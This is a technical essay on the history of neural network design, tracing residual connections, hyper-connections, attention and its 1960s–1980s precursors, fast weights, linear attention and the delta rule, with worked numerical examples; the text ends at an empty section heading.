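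Only a few changes separate the 1997 memory cell from ResNet: layers replace time steps, the gates disappear, and batch normalisation keeps the activations in range. The essential part, an additive path with a weight of exactly 1, is explicit in the LSTM paper. It took 18 years to reach very deep feed-forward networks mainly because hardly anyone had the computing power or data to need them. (Who deserves the credit for residual learning is still in dispute.)

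### Several streams instead of one

In a model as deep as Kimi K3, a plain residual stream would end up as the sum of 187 equally weighted vectors, including the embedding. According to *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), this fixed weighting makes the stream keep growing with depth, which dilutes what each layer adds.

Designers can limit the stream's growth by rescaling it after every addition, as the original transformer did, but then gradients can vanish again. Most current models rescale only the copy that enters each layer. *FLUID* (2026) describes the trade-off as a seesaw, because rescaling only the copy keeps gradients from vanishing but makes neighbouring layers produce very similar vectors, which wastes some of the depth.

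Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, a paper from ByteDance, let the network learn the strengths of its connections. The single stream becomes $n$ parallel streams, typically four. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams before layer $l$, then

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

The row vector $A_l$ blends the four streams into one input for the layer. The column vector $C_l$ sets how much of the layer's output goes into each stream, and the $n \times n$ matrix $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. All three have a fixed learned part and a part that the network computes from the current input. The layer works on a vector of normal width, so the extra arithmetic is small.

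*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, examined this design. In preliminary tests, the mixing matrix $B_l$ accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in training loss. But it also brought back Hochreiter's problem, because a signal crossing many layers is multiplied by all their mixing matrices, and nothing kept the product of those matrices near 1. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the worst-case amplification reached about 3,000, the same as an increase of just over 8% per layer over 100 layers. The model's loss suddenly jumped after around 12,000 training steps.

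The second problem was memory traffic. For each token, an ordinary residual connection reads two vectors and writes one at every layer. Xie and colleagues count about 21 reads and about 13 writes for an unoptimised version with four streams. *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the existing vector into parts instead of widening the stream, which saved memory but kept only some of the benefit.

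DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, requires each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic: no entry is negative, and every row and every column sums to 1. For two streams, one such matrix is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the streams hold the values 10 and 2, they hold 8.4 and 3.6 after mixing, and the total is still 12. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the total stays the same through any number of layers. With one stream, the only doubly stochastic matrix is the number 1, which makes ResNet a special case. But the constraint doesn't preserve the difference between the streams, which falls from 8 to 4.8 in this example and would soon vanish if every layer used the same matrix.

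To produce such a matrix, the model computes 16 unconstrained numbers (for four streams), makes them positive with the exponential function, and then rescales the columns and rows in turn to sum to 1, repeating this 20 times. This rescaling method is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm from 1967.

In the 27-billion-parameter model, mHC cut the largest amplification from about 3,000 to 1.6. Its final training loss was 0.021 lower than with plain residual connections, equivalent to about 2% lower perplexity. The BBH score rose from 43.8 to 51.0 and the MMLU score from 59.0 to 63.4, though unconstrained hyper-connections achieved most of these gains, scoring 48.9 and 63.0. Training with four streams took 6.7% longer, even after DeepSeek's engineers wrote special low-level code to reduce memory traffic. Both versions of *DeepSeek-V4* use mHC with the same 20 rounds of rescaling, and Raschka lists a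 four-stream version in another open model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

Outside DeepSeek, Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, compared the designs at three model sizes. These are their validation losses on one of two datasets:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residual | 3.562 | 3.336 | 3.242 |
| Hyper-Connections | 3.471 | 3.264 | 3.248 |
| mHC | 3.469 | 3.259 | 3.198 |

The unconstrained version lost its advantage at the largest size, which supports DeepSeek's case for the constraint. But mHC's advantage also halved between the smallest and largest models, whereas Xie and colleagues saw only a slight decline between 3 and 27 billion parameters. Yang and Gao also found that 20 rounds of rescaling are sometimes too few, and that over 24 layers the column sums of the combined matrix could be off by as much as 220%. They avoid the rescaling by building each matrix as a weighted average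 of the 24 matrices that reorder four streams, which is always doubly stochastic. This did about as well as mHC and needed no special code.

Trained models may not make much use of the additional streams. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that one stream tends to dominate and that, after an early stage, the mixing matrices often stay close to the identity, so the streams exchange little. The network then behaves much like one with a single residual stream. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's finding that mixing provides most of the benefit. The streams may be underused partly because they start out interchangeable, since performance improved when Alimaskina and colleagues made them different at the start of training.

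### Attention across layers

Moonshot's Attention Residuals keep the outputs of earlier layers separate and let each layer choose among them. If $v_0$ is the token's embedding and $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ are the outputs of the successive half-layers, the input to half-layer $l$ is

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{e^{\,q_l \cdot \text{norm}(v_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,q_l \cdot \text{norm}(v_j)}}$$

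The query $q_l$ is a learned vector that is the same for every token, but the weights still vary from token to token because the outputs $v_i$ do. The weights always sum to 1, so the input no longer grows with depth. However, an earlier output now reaches the layer with weight $\alpha_{l,i}$ instead of 1, and the training signal that returns to it along this connection shrinks by the same factor.

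ResNet had left the carried signal ungated. All three redesigns bring it back under learned control, as the forget gate and highway networks had done:

| Design | Year | What multiplies the carried signal |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1997 | Exactly 1 |
| LSTM with forget gate | 2000 | A learned gate between 0 and 1 |
| Highway network | 2015 | A learned gate between 0 and 1 |
| ResNet | 2015 | Exactly 1 |
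| Hyper-Connections | 2024 | A learned matrix without limits |
| mHC | 2025 | A learned matrix whose rows and columns sum to 1 |
| Attention Residuals | 2026 | Learned weights that sum to 1 |

Keeping every layer's output would take a lot of memory, so Kimi K3 uses a block version. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026), it groups the 93 layers into eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block as ordinary residual connections do, and applies attention only to the block totals and the embedding. Each layer therefore attends to at most nine sources. This helps limit the overhead, which Raschka puts at about 4% in training and 2% in inference.

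According to Moonshot's project description, which codeKK reproduces, a model with plain residual connections would need 25% more training compute to reach the same loss as the block version, which adds only 4% overhead. In a 48-billion-parameter test model, Attention Residuals raised MMLU from 73.5 to 74.6 and BBH from 76.3 to 78.0. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4, but this test has only 198 questions, so its scores are noisy.

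Tests by others are smaller and less uniform. Su trained models of half a billion parameters and got a validation loss of 2.997 with plain residual connections and 2.973 with eight-block Attention Residuals. He also found that full-width vectors aren't necessary for choosing among so few sources. A version that computed the scores from only 128 of the 1,024 numbers in each vector lowered the loss further, to 2.944.

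By contrast, *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) found that attention across layers raised perplexity by 6.9% in a model of about 1 billion parameters and by 6.6% in one of 7.6 billion. Their reimplementation applied attention to the running total after each layer instead of to the separate outputs. Neighbouring totals are nearly identical, so a softmax gives them nearly equal weights. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that variant than against Moonshot's design. Luo and colleagues then applied attention to the change made by each group of layers and added the selected changes to an intact residual stream. This made perplexity in the larger model 8.2% lower than with plain connections. Training ran about a third slower, which suggests that Moonshot's low overhead depends on careful engineering.

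In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) also keep the ordinary stream and add a separate fixed-size memory that every layer can read and update. In models of 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, they report lower perplexity than with plain residual connections, mHC or Attention Residuals. By removing parts of the design, they showed that keeping the memory separate from the ordinary stream was important.

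## Attention and its ancestors

Attention Residuals combine a network's layers using the kind of weighted average that transformers normally apply to tokens. Statisticians computed averages of this kind in 1964, and three proposals from the 1980s contain other parts of the calculation.

### The formula and a worked example

An attention layer multiplies each token's current vector $h$ by three learned tables of weights:

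$$q = W_Q h, \qquad k = W_K h, \qquad v = W_V h$$

These are the token's query, key and value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with every available key and averages the values accordingly:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Take the text "The kettle is on the" again, and suppose that the last "the" has the query (1, 2, 0, 1). For three of the earlier tokens, the calculation could look like this:

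| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| on | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| is | (1, 0, 0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (10, 10) |

The output is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (10, 10) = (7.55, 3.35), which is mostly the value for "kettle".

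Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, "kettle" would have a weight of 0.867. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, added the division because dot products grow with the number of entries in the vectors. If each vector has 64 random entries of variance 1, a typical dot product is around 8 or −8. A softmax over scores this spread out gives almost all the weight to one key, and the gradients become tiny.

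### Kernel regression

Nadaraya and Watson independently worked out how to estimate a smooth curve from scattered measurements. To guess the price of a 70-square-metre flat, for example, one can average the prices of all recorded flats and give more weight to those of similar size. With sizes $x_i$ and prices $y_i$, the estimate at size $x$ is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x - x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x - x_j)}$$

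where $K$ is a bump-shaped function, such as the Gaussian $e^{-|x - x_i|^2/2b^2}$ with width $b$. The new flat's size is the query, the recorded sizes are the keys and the prices are the values.

The resemblance is exact when all keys have the same length and $b^2 = \sqrt{d}$. For vectors, $|q - k_i|^2 = |q|^2 + |k_i|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k_i$. The term $|q|^2$ is the same in every exponential, so it cancels in the fraction. With keys of equal length, $|k_i|^2$ cancels too, and the weights become a softmax of $q \cdot k_i / b^2$. Substituting $b^2 = \sqrt{d}$ gives the attention formula.

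The robotics paper *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) describes a softmax over stored examples as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator "in a learned metric". In the original 1964 estimator, the metric was not learned. The statistician chose the measure of similarity and at most tuned its width. This works for comparing floor areas, but no ready-made distance between words would make "kettle" relevant to a particular occurrence of "the".

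### Three proposals from the 1980s

The physicist John Hopfield built a memory from $d$ units, each either +1 or −1. To store patterns $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, he set the connection weights to $W = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. Given a query $q$, the network repeatedly replaces it with the signs of $Wq$. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, showed that such a network can recover an entire memory from a sufficiently large part of it. Multiplying out the weights reveals the link with attention:

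$$Wq = \sum_i (x_i \cdot q)\, x_i$$

This is a sum of stored patterns, each weighted by its dot product with the query. Unlike standard attention, it has no softmax, and each pattern is both key and value.

Without a softmax, the memory can store relatively few patterns for its size. Suppose there are 100 units and the query matches one pattern at 90 positions. Its dot product with that pattern is 80, while its dot product with an unrelated pattern is typically around 10 or −10. A few unrelated patterns do little harm, but the contributions of many add up. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) puts the capacity at about $0.138d$ patterns for $d$ units, even if one tolerates small errors. With 100 units, that is about 14 patterns.

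David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland described sigma-pi units in 1986. An ordinary unit adds up weighted activations, while a sigma-pi unit adds up weighted products of activations, as in $\sum w_{ij}\, a_i a_j$. If $a_i$ is zero, $a_j$ has no effect through that term, so one unit can act as a gate for another. Attention also multiplies activations by activations, once to compare queries with keys and once to weight the values. Unlike a sigma-pi unit, it searches a set of stored items and gives them weights that sum to one. A sigma-pi unit also needs a separate weight for every product, so it would need about 500,000 weights to cover every pair of 1,000 inputs. An attention layer uses the same three weight matrices however long the text is.

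Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, described in a 1988 book, came closest to attention. It has storage locations at a small random sample of all possible long binary addresses. To store an item, the memory adds the item's content to every location whose address differs from the item's in at most $r$ bits. To read, it sums the contents of all locations within $r$ bits of the query and takes a majority vote on each bit. Items with addresses close to the query's are stored in more of these locations, so they count for more.

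Unlike Hopfield's memory, sparse distributed memory can keep addresses and contents separate. It can store the alphabet by putting each letter at the address for the one before it, with "B" at the address for "A" and "C" at the address for "B". It therefore has keys, values and similarity-based averaging, but the keys are not learned. *Sparse distributed memory and related models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes the memory as two tables of weights. The first determines the locations' addresses and is "fixed and possibly random", and only the second changes.

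### Learned attention in 2014

Early neural translation systems consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into a single vector of fixed length, and a decoder turned that vector into a translation. Long sentences came out badly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a vector $h_j$ for each source word. Before producing word $i$ of the translation, the decoder, whose state was $s_{i-1}$, scored all of these vectors and averaged them:

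$$e_{ij} = u^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j), \qquad c_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{e_{ik}}}\, h_j$$

A small neural network with weights $W$, $U$ and $u$ computes the score. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation could train this network together with the rest of the system, using only the error in the translation. The training data did not label which French word corresponded to which English one.

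Bahdanau and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. After training on English–French sentences of up to 50 words, the system scored 26.75 with attention and 17.82 without. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the system with attention scored 21.50, higher than the plain system trained on longer ones. In one long sentence, the plain system turned "based on his status as a health care worker" into French for "based on his state of health", while the system with attention translated the phrase correctly. The established phrase-based program Moses still scored higher overall, with 33.30 to 28.45 for the best attention model, but slightly lower on sentences without rare words.

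The paper names Alex Graves's 2013 handwriting generator as a similar approach. Its focus could only move forward along the text, whereas a translator's must also move backward, as when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne". The paper cites none of the four older devices.

A month later, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) at DeepMind took a different route in *Neural Turing Machines*. They attached a memory with many rows to a neural network called the controller. To read, the controller produces a key and a positive number $\beta$. The weight on each row is a softmax of $\beta$ times the cosine similarity between the key and the row, and the controller reads the weighted average of the rows. To write, it partly erases every row in proportion to its weight and then adds new content. It can also shift its focus to neighbouring rows, which helps it go through a list.

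An ordinary computer reads one memory location at a time. That is hard to train by gradient descent, because a small change in the lookup key usually has no effect and occasionally selects a different location. The Neural Turing Machine read and wrote a little at every location, which made the effect gradual. It learned from examples of inputs and outputs to copy, sort and recall associated items. Graves and colleagues acknowledged that their matching by content was related to Hopfield's. The main new part was the training, which taught the controller what to store and what to look for.

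### What the transformer removed

By 2017 attention was common in translation systems, but almost always alongside a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent network, so information could pass between tokens only through attention. Queries, keys and values could now all come from the same sentence, an arrangement called self-attention.

Removing the recurrent network eliminated step-by-step processing. Attention also connects any two tokens directly, so the training signal doesn't have to persist through hundreds of steps between them. However, the arithmetic grows as $n^2 d$ for $n$ tokens and vectors of width $d$, compared with $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer. For a sentence of 50 tokens and the original width of 512, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer. For a million tokens at Kimi K3's width, it would need about 140 times as much.

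Without recurrence, the network needed some additions. A weighted average ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a position signal to the embeddings. A single average also blurs different kinds of information together, so they ran eight smaller attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Residual connections served the purpose that gates had served in recurrent networks, as *Machine Learning* (2025) points out. They also replaced the small scoring network with a dot product, which runs much faster on hardware built for multiplying matrices.

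The smaller of the two main transformer models trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors and scored 27.3 BLEU on English–German translation. The previous best score was 26.36, from a combination of several convolutional networks whose training took about 23 times as much arithmetic. The larger transformer scored 28.4.

| Device | Year | How it combines stored items | Separate keys and values | Learned queries and keys |
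|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 1964 | Weighted average | Yes | No |
| Hopfield network | 1982 | Weighted sum, then signs | No | No |
| Sigma-pi unit | 1986 | No stored items, only products of inputs | No | No |
| Sparse distributed memory | 1988 | Weighted average, then majority vote | Yes | No |
| Translation with attention | 2014 | Weighted average | Partly: the score uses a transformed copy | Yes |
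| Neural Turing Machine | 2014 | Weighted average | No | Yes |
| Transformer | 2017 | Weighted average | Yes | Yes |

### Deriving attention from the older memories

Hopfield's original network lowers an energy of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (x_i \cdot q)^2$ until it settles in a minimum. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with higher powers, which raised the storage capacity. Mete Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential in 2017 and found that the capacity for binary patterns could reach $2^{d/2}$. Ramsauer and colleagues, whose senior member was Sepp Hochreiter, adapted this version to continuous numbers by taking a logarithm and adding a term that keeps $q$ from growing without limit:

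$$E(q) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\,\beta\, x_i \cdot q} + \frac{1}{2}|q|^2 + \text{constant}$$

At a minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

$$q = \sum_i \frac{e^{\,\beta\, x_i \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{\,\beta\, x_j \cdot q}}\, x_i$$

The new network's update replaces $q$ with the right-hand side, which is softmax attention when $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$. In the example with 100 units, $\beta$ would be 0.1, and the matching pattern, with its score of 80, would outweigh a pattern with a score of 10 by about 1,100 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. This larger ratio is what lets the network hold so many more patterns.

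The Hopfield update matches attention only for a single head without learned projections, as *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states. Ramsauer and colleagues added $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ by hand to get the transformer's version, because minimising the energy does not produce them. A Hopfield network also repeats its update until it settles, whereas an attention layer applies it once. One update is typically enough if the stored patterns are very different from one another.

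If the stored patterns are not well separated, a Hopfield network can settle on a mixture of several memories. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) tries to remove this drawback. Yet Ramsauer and colleagues found that trained transformers mostly compute such mixtures, averaging broadly in the first layers and over smaller groups of tokens in later ones. Most attention heads therefore do not recall a single stored item, which was the purpose of Hopfield's memory.

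*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) starts from the number of locations that a query shares with a stored item. For items close to the query, this number falls roughly exponentially with the number of differing bits. If all vectors have length 1, the number of differing bits corresponds to $\tfrac{n}{2}(1 - q \cdot k)$, where $n$ is the number of bits in an address. Each item's weight is then approximately proportional to $e^{\beta\, q \cdot k}$, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives a softmax.

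This result is an approximation and requires a suitable $\beta$. It also replaces binary vectors with continuous ones and drops the majority vote. It fails for distant items because Kanerva's weight is exactly zero beyond $2r$ differing bits, while a softmax weight is never zero. Ordinary transformers don't fix the length of queries and keys, but one variant does, and it learns $\beta$ in training. In translation models of this variant, $\beta$ ended up between 10 and 25, within the range that would suit Kanerva's memory. Bricken and Pehlevan call the range for Kanerva's memory only a weak reference, because its calculation assumes random patterns and trained vectors are far from random.

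### Whether attention was available in 1988

Attention could arguably have been developed in the late 1980s. Kanerva's memory had separate keys and values and nearly the same weights as attention, and backpropagation was already well known. The memory was not obscure either. *Sparse Distributed Memory Prototype* (Flynn, Kanerva and colleagues, 1988) set out the principles of a hardware version, and *Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory* (Rogers, 1988) recommended the method for the Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer.

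But an equivalence found afterwards is weak evidence of availability, because such equivalences are easy to come by. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write the weights of a layer after training as the starting weights plus one term for each training input $x_t$ and its error signal $e_t$. The layer's output for a new input $x$ is then

$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

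The sum is attention without the softmax, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Irie and colleagues note that the mathematics dates from 1964. By this reasoning, Widrow and Hoff's adaptive circuit of 1960 also contained a form of attention, but nobody could have learned from it how to build a translation system. Bricken and Pehlevan knew which formula they were aiming for when they chose the vector lengths and $\beta$, whereas a reader in 1988 had no reason to make those choices.

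Learned keys also matter a great deal in practice. Wang gave a robot controller a memory of 16,000 recorded moments and had it act on a softmax average of the movements that followed them. In early tests on one task, handing over a cube, the controller never succeeded within eight seconds when its keys were trained on visual similarity alone. When the training also gave similar keys to moments followed by similar movements, the controller succeeded 70% of the time using the same 1964 average.

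The weighting formula, by contrast, has changed repeatedly. Bahdanau and colleagues scored with a small network, Graves and colleagues with cosine similarity, and Vaswani and colleagues with a scaled dot product. Most of Kimi K3's attention layers use linear attention, which omits the softmax. All four designs learn their queries and keys. Later designers have thus found the weighting formula, which attention shares with the older devices, the easiest part to replace.

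Turning Kanerva's memory into a transformer layer takes three main changes: a smooth weighting instead of a fixed radius, trained layers that compute the queries, keys and values, and a way to stack the result. The original design is hard to stack, as Bricken and Pehlevan acknowledge, because it needs its addresses and contents in advance, and those of a higher layer don't exist until the layers below have computed them. None of these changes requires mathematics unknown in 1988, but Kanerva did not suggest the most important step, which is training the addresses on the task itself.

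## Fast weights and the delta rule

Standard attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. Most of Kimi K3's attention layers instead write all these pairs into a fixed-size matrix. Researchers call this kind of memory fast weights, and the idea goes back to the early 1980s.

### A memory between weights and activations

In 1981 the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed connections whose strength changes while a network processes an input, making them less permanent than fixed weights but longer-lasting than activations. In his model, each connection's strength was a slow weight multiplied by a fast one that depended on the context. He wanted networks to bind items together temporarily, such as an object and its colour. In a 1987 study of retraining, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut added the slow and fast weights instead of multiplying them, and gave them different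 learning rates.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out that before 1991 no network had learned by gradient descent how to change fast weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber built one that year. It consisted of a slow network with ordinary trained weights and a fast network with a weight matrix $S$. At each step the slow network read the input $x_t$ and produced two vectors, whose outer product it added to $S$. In current notation, and with a separate query for reading, the design is

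$$k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t, \qquad q_t = W_Q x_t$$

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t q_t$$

The outer product $v k^\top$ is a table of every entry of $v$ multiplied by every entry of $k$. Multiplying this table by a query gives $v\,(k \cdot q)$, so a query that matches the key returns the value. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can train the slow network to produce useful keys and values. In the original version, the fast network received $x_t$ instead of a query, and a squashing function limited $S$ after each write.

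$S$ consists of activations, but the network uses it as a layer of weights. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) contrasts this matrix with the state of a conventional recurrent network, which is a vector. With vectors of 128 entries, the matrix holds 16,384 numbers and the vector holds 128.

### A worked example

Suppose a text mentions that Anna is 10, Ben is 20 and Carla is 30. The names supply the keys and the ages are the values. Let Anna's key be (1, 0) and Ben's (0, 1). Each value is a single number, so $S$ is a single row. After the first two facts it is

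$$S = 10 \times (1, 0) + 20 \times (0, 1) = (10, 20)$$

Anna's key returns 10 × 1 + 20 × 0 = 10, and Ben's returns 20. Recall is perfect because the two keys are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero.

In two dimensions, a third key can't be orthogonal to both of the others. If Carla's key is (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, adding 30 × (0.6, 0.8) changes $S$ to (28, 44). Her key then returns 28 × 0.6 + 44 × 0.8 = 52 instead of 30, and the other two ages are now wrong as well.

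The delta rule first reads what the memory returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + b_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top$$

Here $b_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to write. If $b_t = 1$ and $S$ starts again at (10, 20), Carla's key returns 10 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.8 = 22, which is 8 too low. The rule adds 8 × (0.6, 0.8) to $S$, which becomes (14.8, 26.4).

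| Key | Correct age | Returned after plain addition | Returned after the delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 28 | 14.8 |
| Ben | 20 | 44 | 26.4 |
| Carla | 30 | 52 | 30 |

Carla's age is now right, and the errors for Anna and Ben are about a quarter of what they were. No rule could store all three ages exactly, because any row that returns 10 for Anna and 20 for Ben must return 22 for Carla.

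The delta rule helps most when a fact changes. If Ben's 21st birthday appears in the text before Carla does, the additive memory adds 21 to the stored 20 and returns 41. The delta rule adds only the difference, 1, so Ben's key returns 21 and Anna's still returns 10.

Widrow and Hoff devised the delta rule in 1960 to train their adaptive circuit. The rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}|Sk - v|^2$. In a language model, the trained network applies the same step to a temporary matrix $S$ at every token, using a key $k$, a value $v$ and a write strength that it computes itself.

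### From decaying memories to linear attention

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, argued that there is no good reason to restrict networks to weights and activations, because synapses change at many different speeds. Their recurrent network stores each hidden state $h_t$ in a decaying matrix, which *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) writes as

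$$A_t = \lambda A_{t-1} + \eta\, h_t h_t^\top$$

Before the network settles on its next hidden state, it refines a provisional version $h$ several times with the help of $A_t h$. Written out, this product is

$$A_t h = \eta \sum_{\tau \le t} \lambda^{t-\tau}\,(h_\tau \cdot h)\, h_\tau$$

This is a form of attention that weights earlier states by both similarity and recency. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, a state from ten steps ago counts about 35% as much as the newest one. Ba and colleagues considered this mechanism more plausible for a brain than ordinary attention because it doesn't need stored copies of past activity. However, their network used each hidden state as both key and value, as Hopfield's memory did, whereas the 1991 network had learned to produce separate keys and values.

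Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, arrived at a similar matrix from the transformer. Softmax attention weights each value by $e^{q \cdot k_i}$, so it has to compare every new query with every earlier key. They replaced the exponential with a product $\phi(k_i) \cdot \phi(q)$, where $\phi$ is a simple function that makes every entry positive. The query then has the same effect on every term and can move outside the sum:

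$$\frac{\sum_i v_i\,\big(\phi(k_i) \cdot \phi(q)\big)}{\sum_j \phi(k_j) \cdot \phi(q)} = \frac{S\,\phi(q)}{z \cdot \phi(q)}, \qquad S = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top, \quad z = \sum_j \phi(k_j)$$

A network can update $S$ and $z$ token by token and discard the keys and values. Doubling the length of a text then doubles the computation instead of quadrupling it. If keys and values have 128 entries each, $S$ takes as much space as the keys and values of 64 tokens.

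Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that their linear attention gave results similar in quality to the standard transformer's and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. Schlag and colleagues, however, measured 26.8 BLEU for this linear attention on English–German translation, compared with 27.7 for the standard transformer, and found a wider gap in language modelling.

### What the equivalence of 2021 covers

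Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention and the fast-weight network of 1991 are the same calculation, apart from the division by $z \cdot \phi(q)$ and details such as the separate query. If $K$ and $V$ are matrices whose columns are the keys and values so far, attention without the softmax is

$$V (K^\top q) = (V K^\top)\, q$$

The left side compares the query with every key, then adds up the values. The right side multiplies the query by the matrix the 1991 network would have built.

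The equivalence doesn't extend to standard attention, because no finite matrix can reproduce the softmax exactly. The GPT models use the softmax, so they are not fast-weight networks in this sense. The difference greatly affects recall, as it did in the later Hopfield networks.

The comparison also implies a limit on memory capacity. If keys have $d$ entries, at most $d$ keys can be orthogonal, and any further key must overlap with some of the others. Schlag and colleagues tested this by giving networks a list of random key–value pairs and having them retrieve one of the values. With 64-entry keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Versions of $\phi$ that expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 entries raised the limit accordingly. Softmax attention did better than all of them, although its training did not fully converge with more than 500 pairs.

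Their remedy for an overfull memory was the delta rule, with a write strength $b_t$ that the network computes from the current token. In a second test, the networks read 40 pairs drawn from only 20 keys, so that many keys received a new value along the way. Plain addition failed, and the delta rule learned the task. The researchers then trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of long Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity:

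| | 40 million weights | 90 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear attention, plain addition | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear attention, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |

The delta rule closed about two thirds of the gap in the smaller model and somewhat under half in the larger one. It made a much bigger difference when the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next. The additive version's perplexity then rose above 260, while the delta version's was 29.4. A transformer that stored its earlier activations reached 25.5 but needed about 48 times as much memory. It had a perplexity of 65.5 when limited to the same amount of memory as the delta version.

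### Computing the updates in blocks

The delta rule was poorly suited to training on graphics processors. To compute what to write for one token, the network first has to read a memory that already contains the corrections for all earlier tokens. The 2021 program therefore processed each text one token at a time, which left most of the processor idle, and it was unclear how to train large models this way.

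Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, found a way around this. The memory is always a sum of outer products $u_i k_i^\top$, where $u_i$ is the correction that the rule wrote for token $i$. Each correction follows from the earlier ones:

$$u_t = b_t \Big( v_t - \sum_{i<t} u_i\,(k_i \cdot k_t) \Big)$$

For the three ages, with all write strengths equal to 1, this gives $u_1 = 10$, $u_2 = 20$ and $u_3 = 30 - (10 \times 0.6 + 20 \times 0.8) = 8$, the same correction as before. The formula requires only the dot products between keys, not the matrix $S$ at each step. A graphics processor can compute all the dot products at once, and solving a small system of linear equations then gives the corrections.

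This system would be enormous for a whole book, so the program splits the text into blocks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, solves one system per block and passes $S$ only from one block to the next. With 64-token blocks, a text of 4,096 tokens takes 64 consecutive steps instead of 4,096. The method produces the same result as the step-by-step rule.

This change made the delta rule practical at scale, and it relied on a compact way of multiplying many reflections that Christian Bischof and Charles Van Loan had published in the 1980s. It also helped to rescale the keys to Euclidean length 1, instead of making the absolute values of their entries sum to 1 as in 2021. In models of 340 million parameters, this smaller change cut perplexity from 31.1 to 28.0.

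With the new method, Yang and colleagues trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters, called DeltaNet like its 2021 predecessor, on 100 billion tokens. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.87, practically the same as the 16.85 of a comparable transformer. But it was worse at extracting facts from web pages, getting 49.5% right compared with the transformer's 66.6%. Putting standard attention back into two of the layers raised its accuracy to 71.0% and lowered perplexity to 16.55. A larger DeltaNet, with 3 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, averaged 59.8 on six general tests, compared with 62.3 for a transformer trained the same way.

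### Forget gates for the matrix

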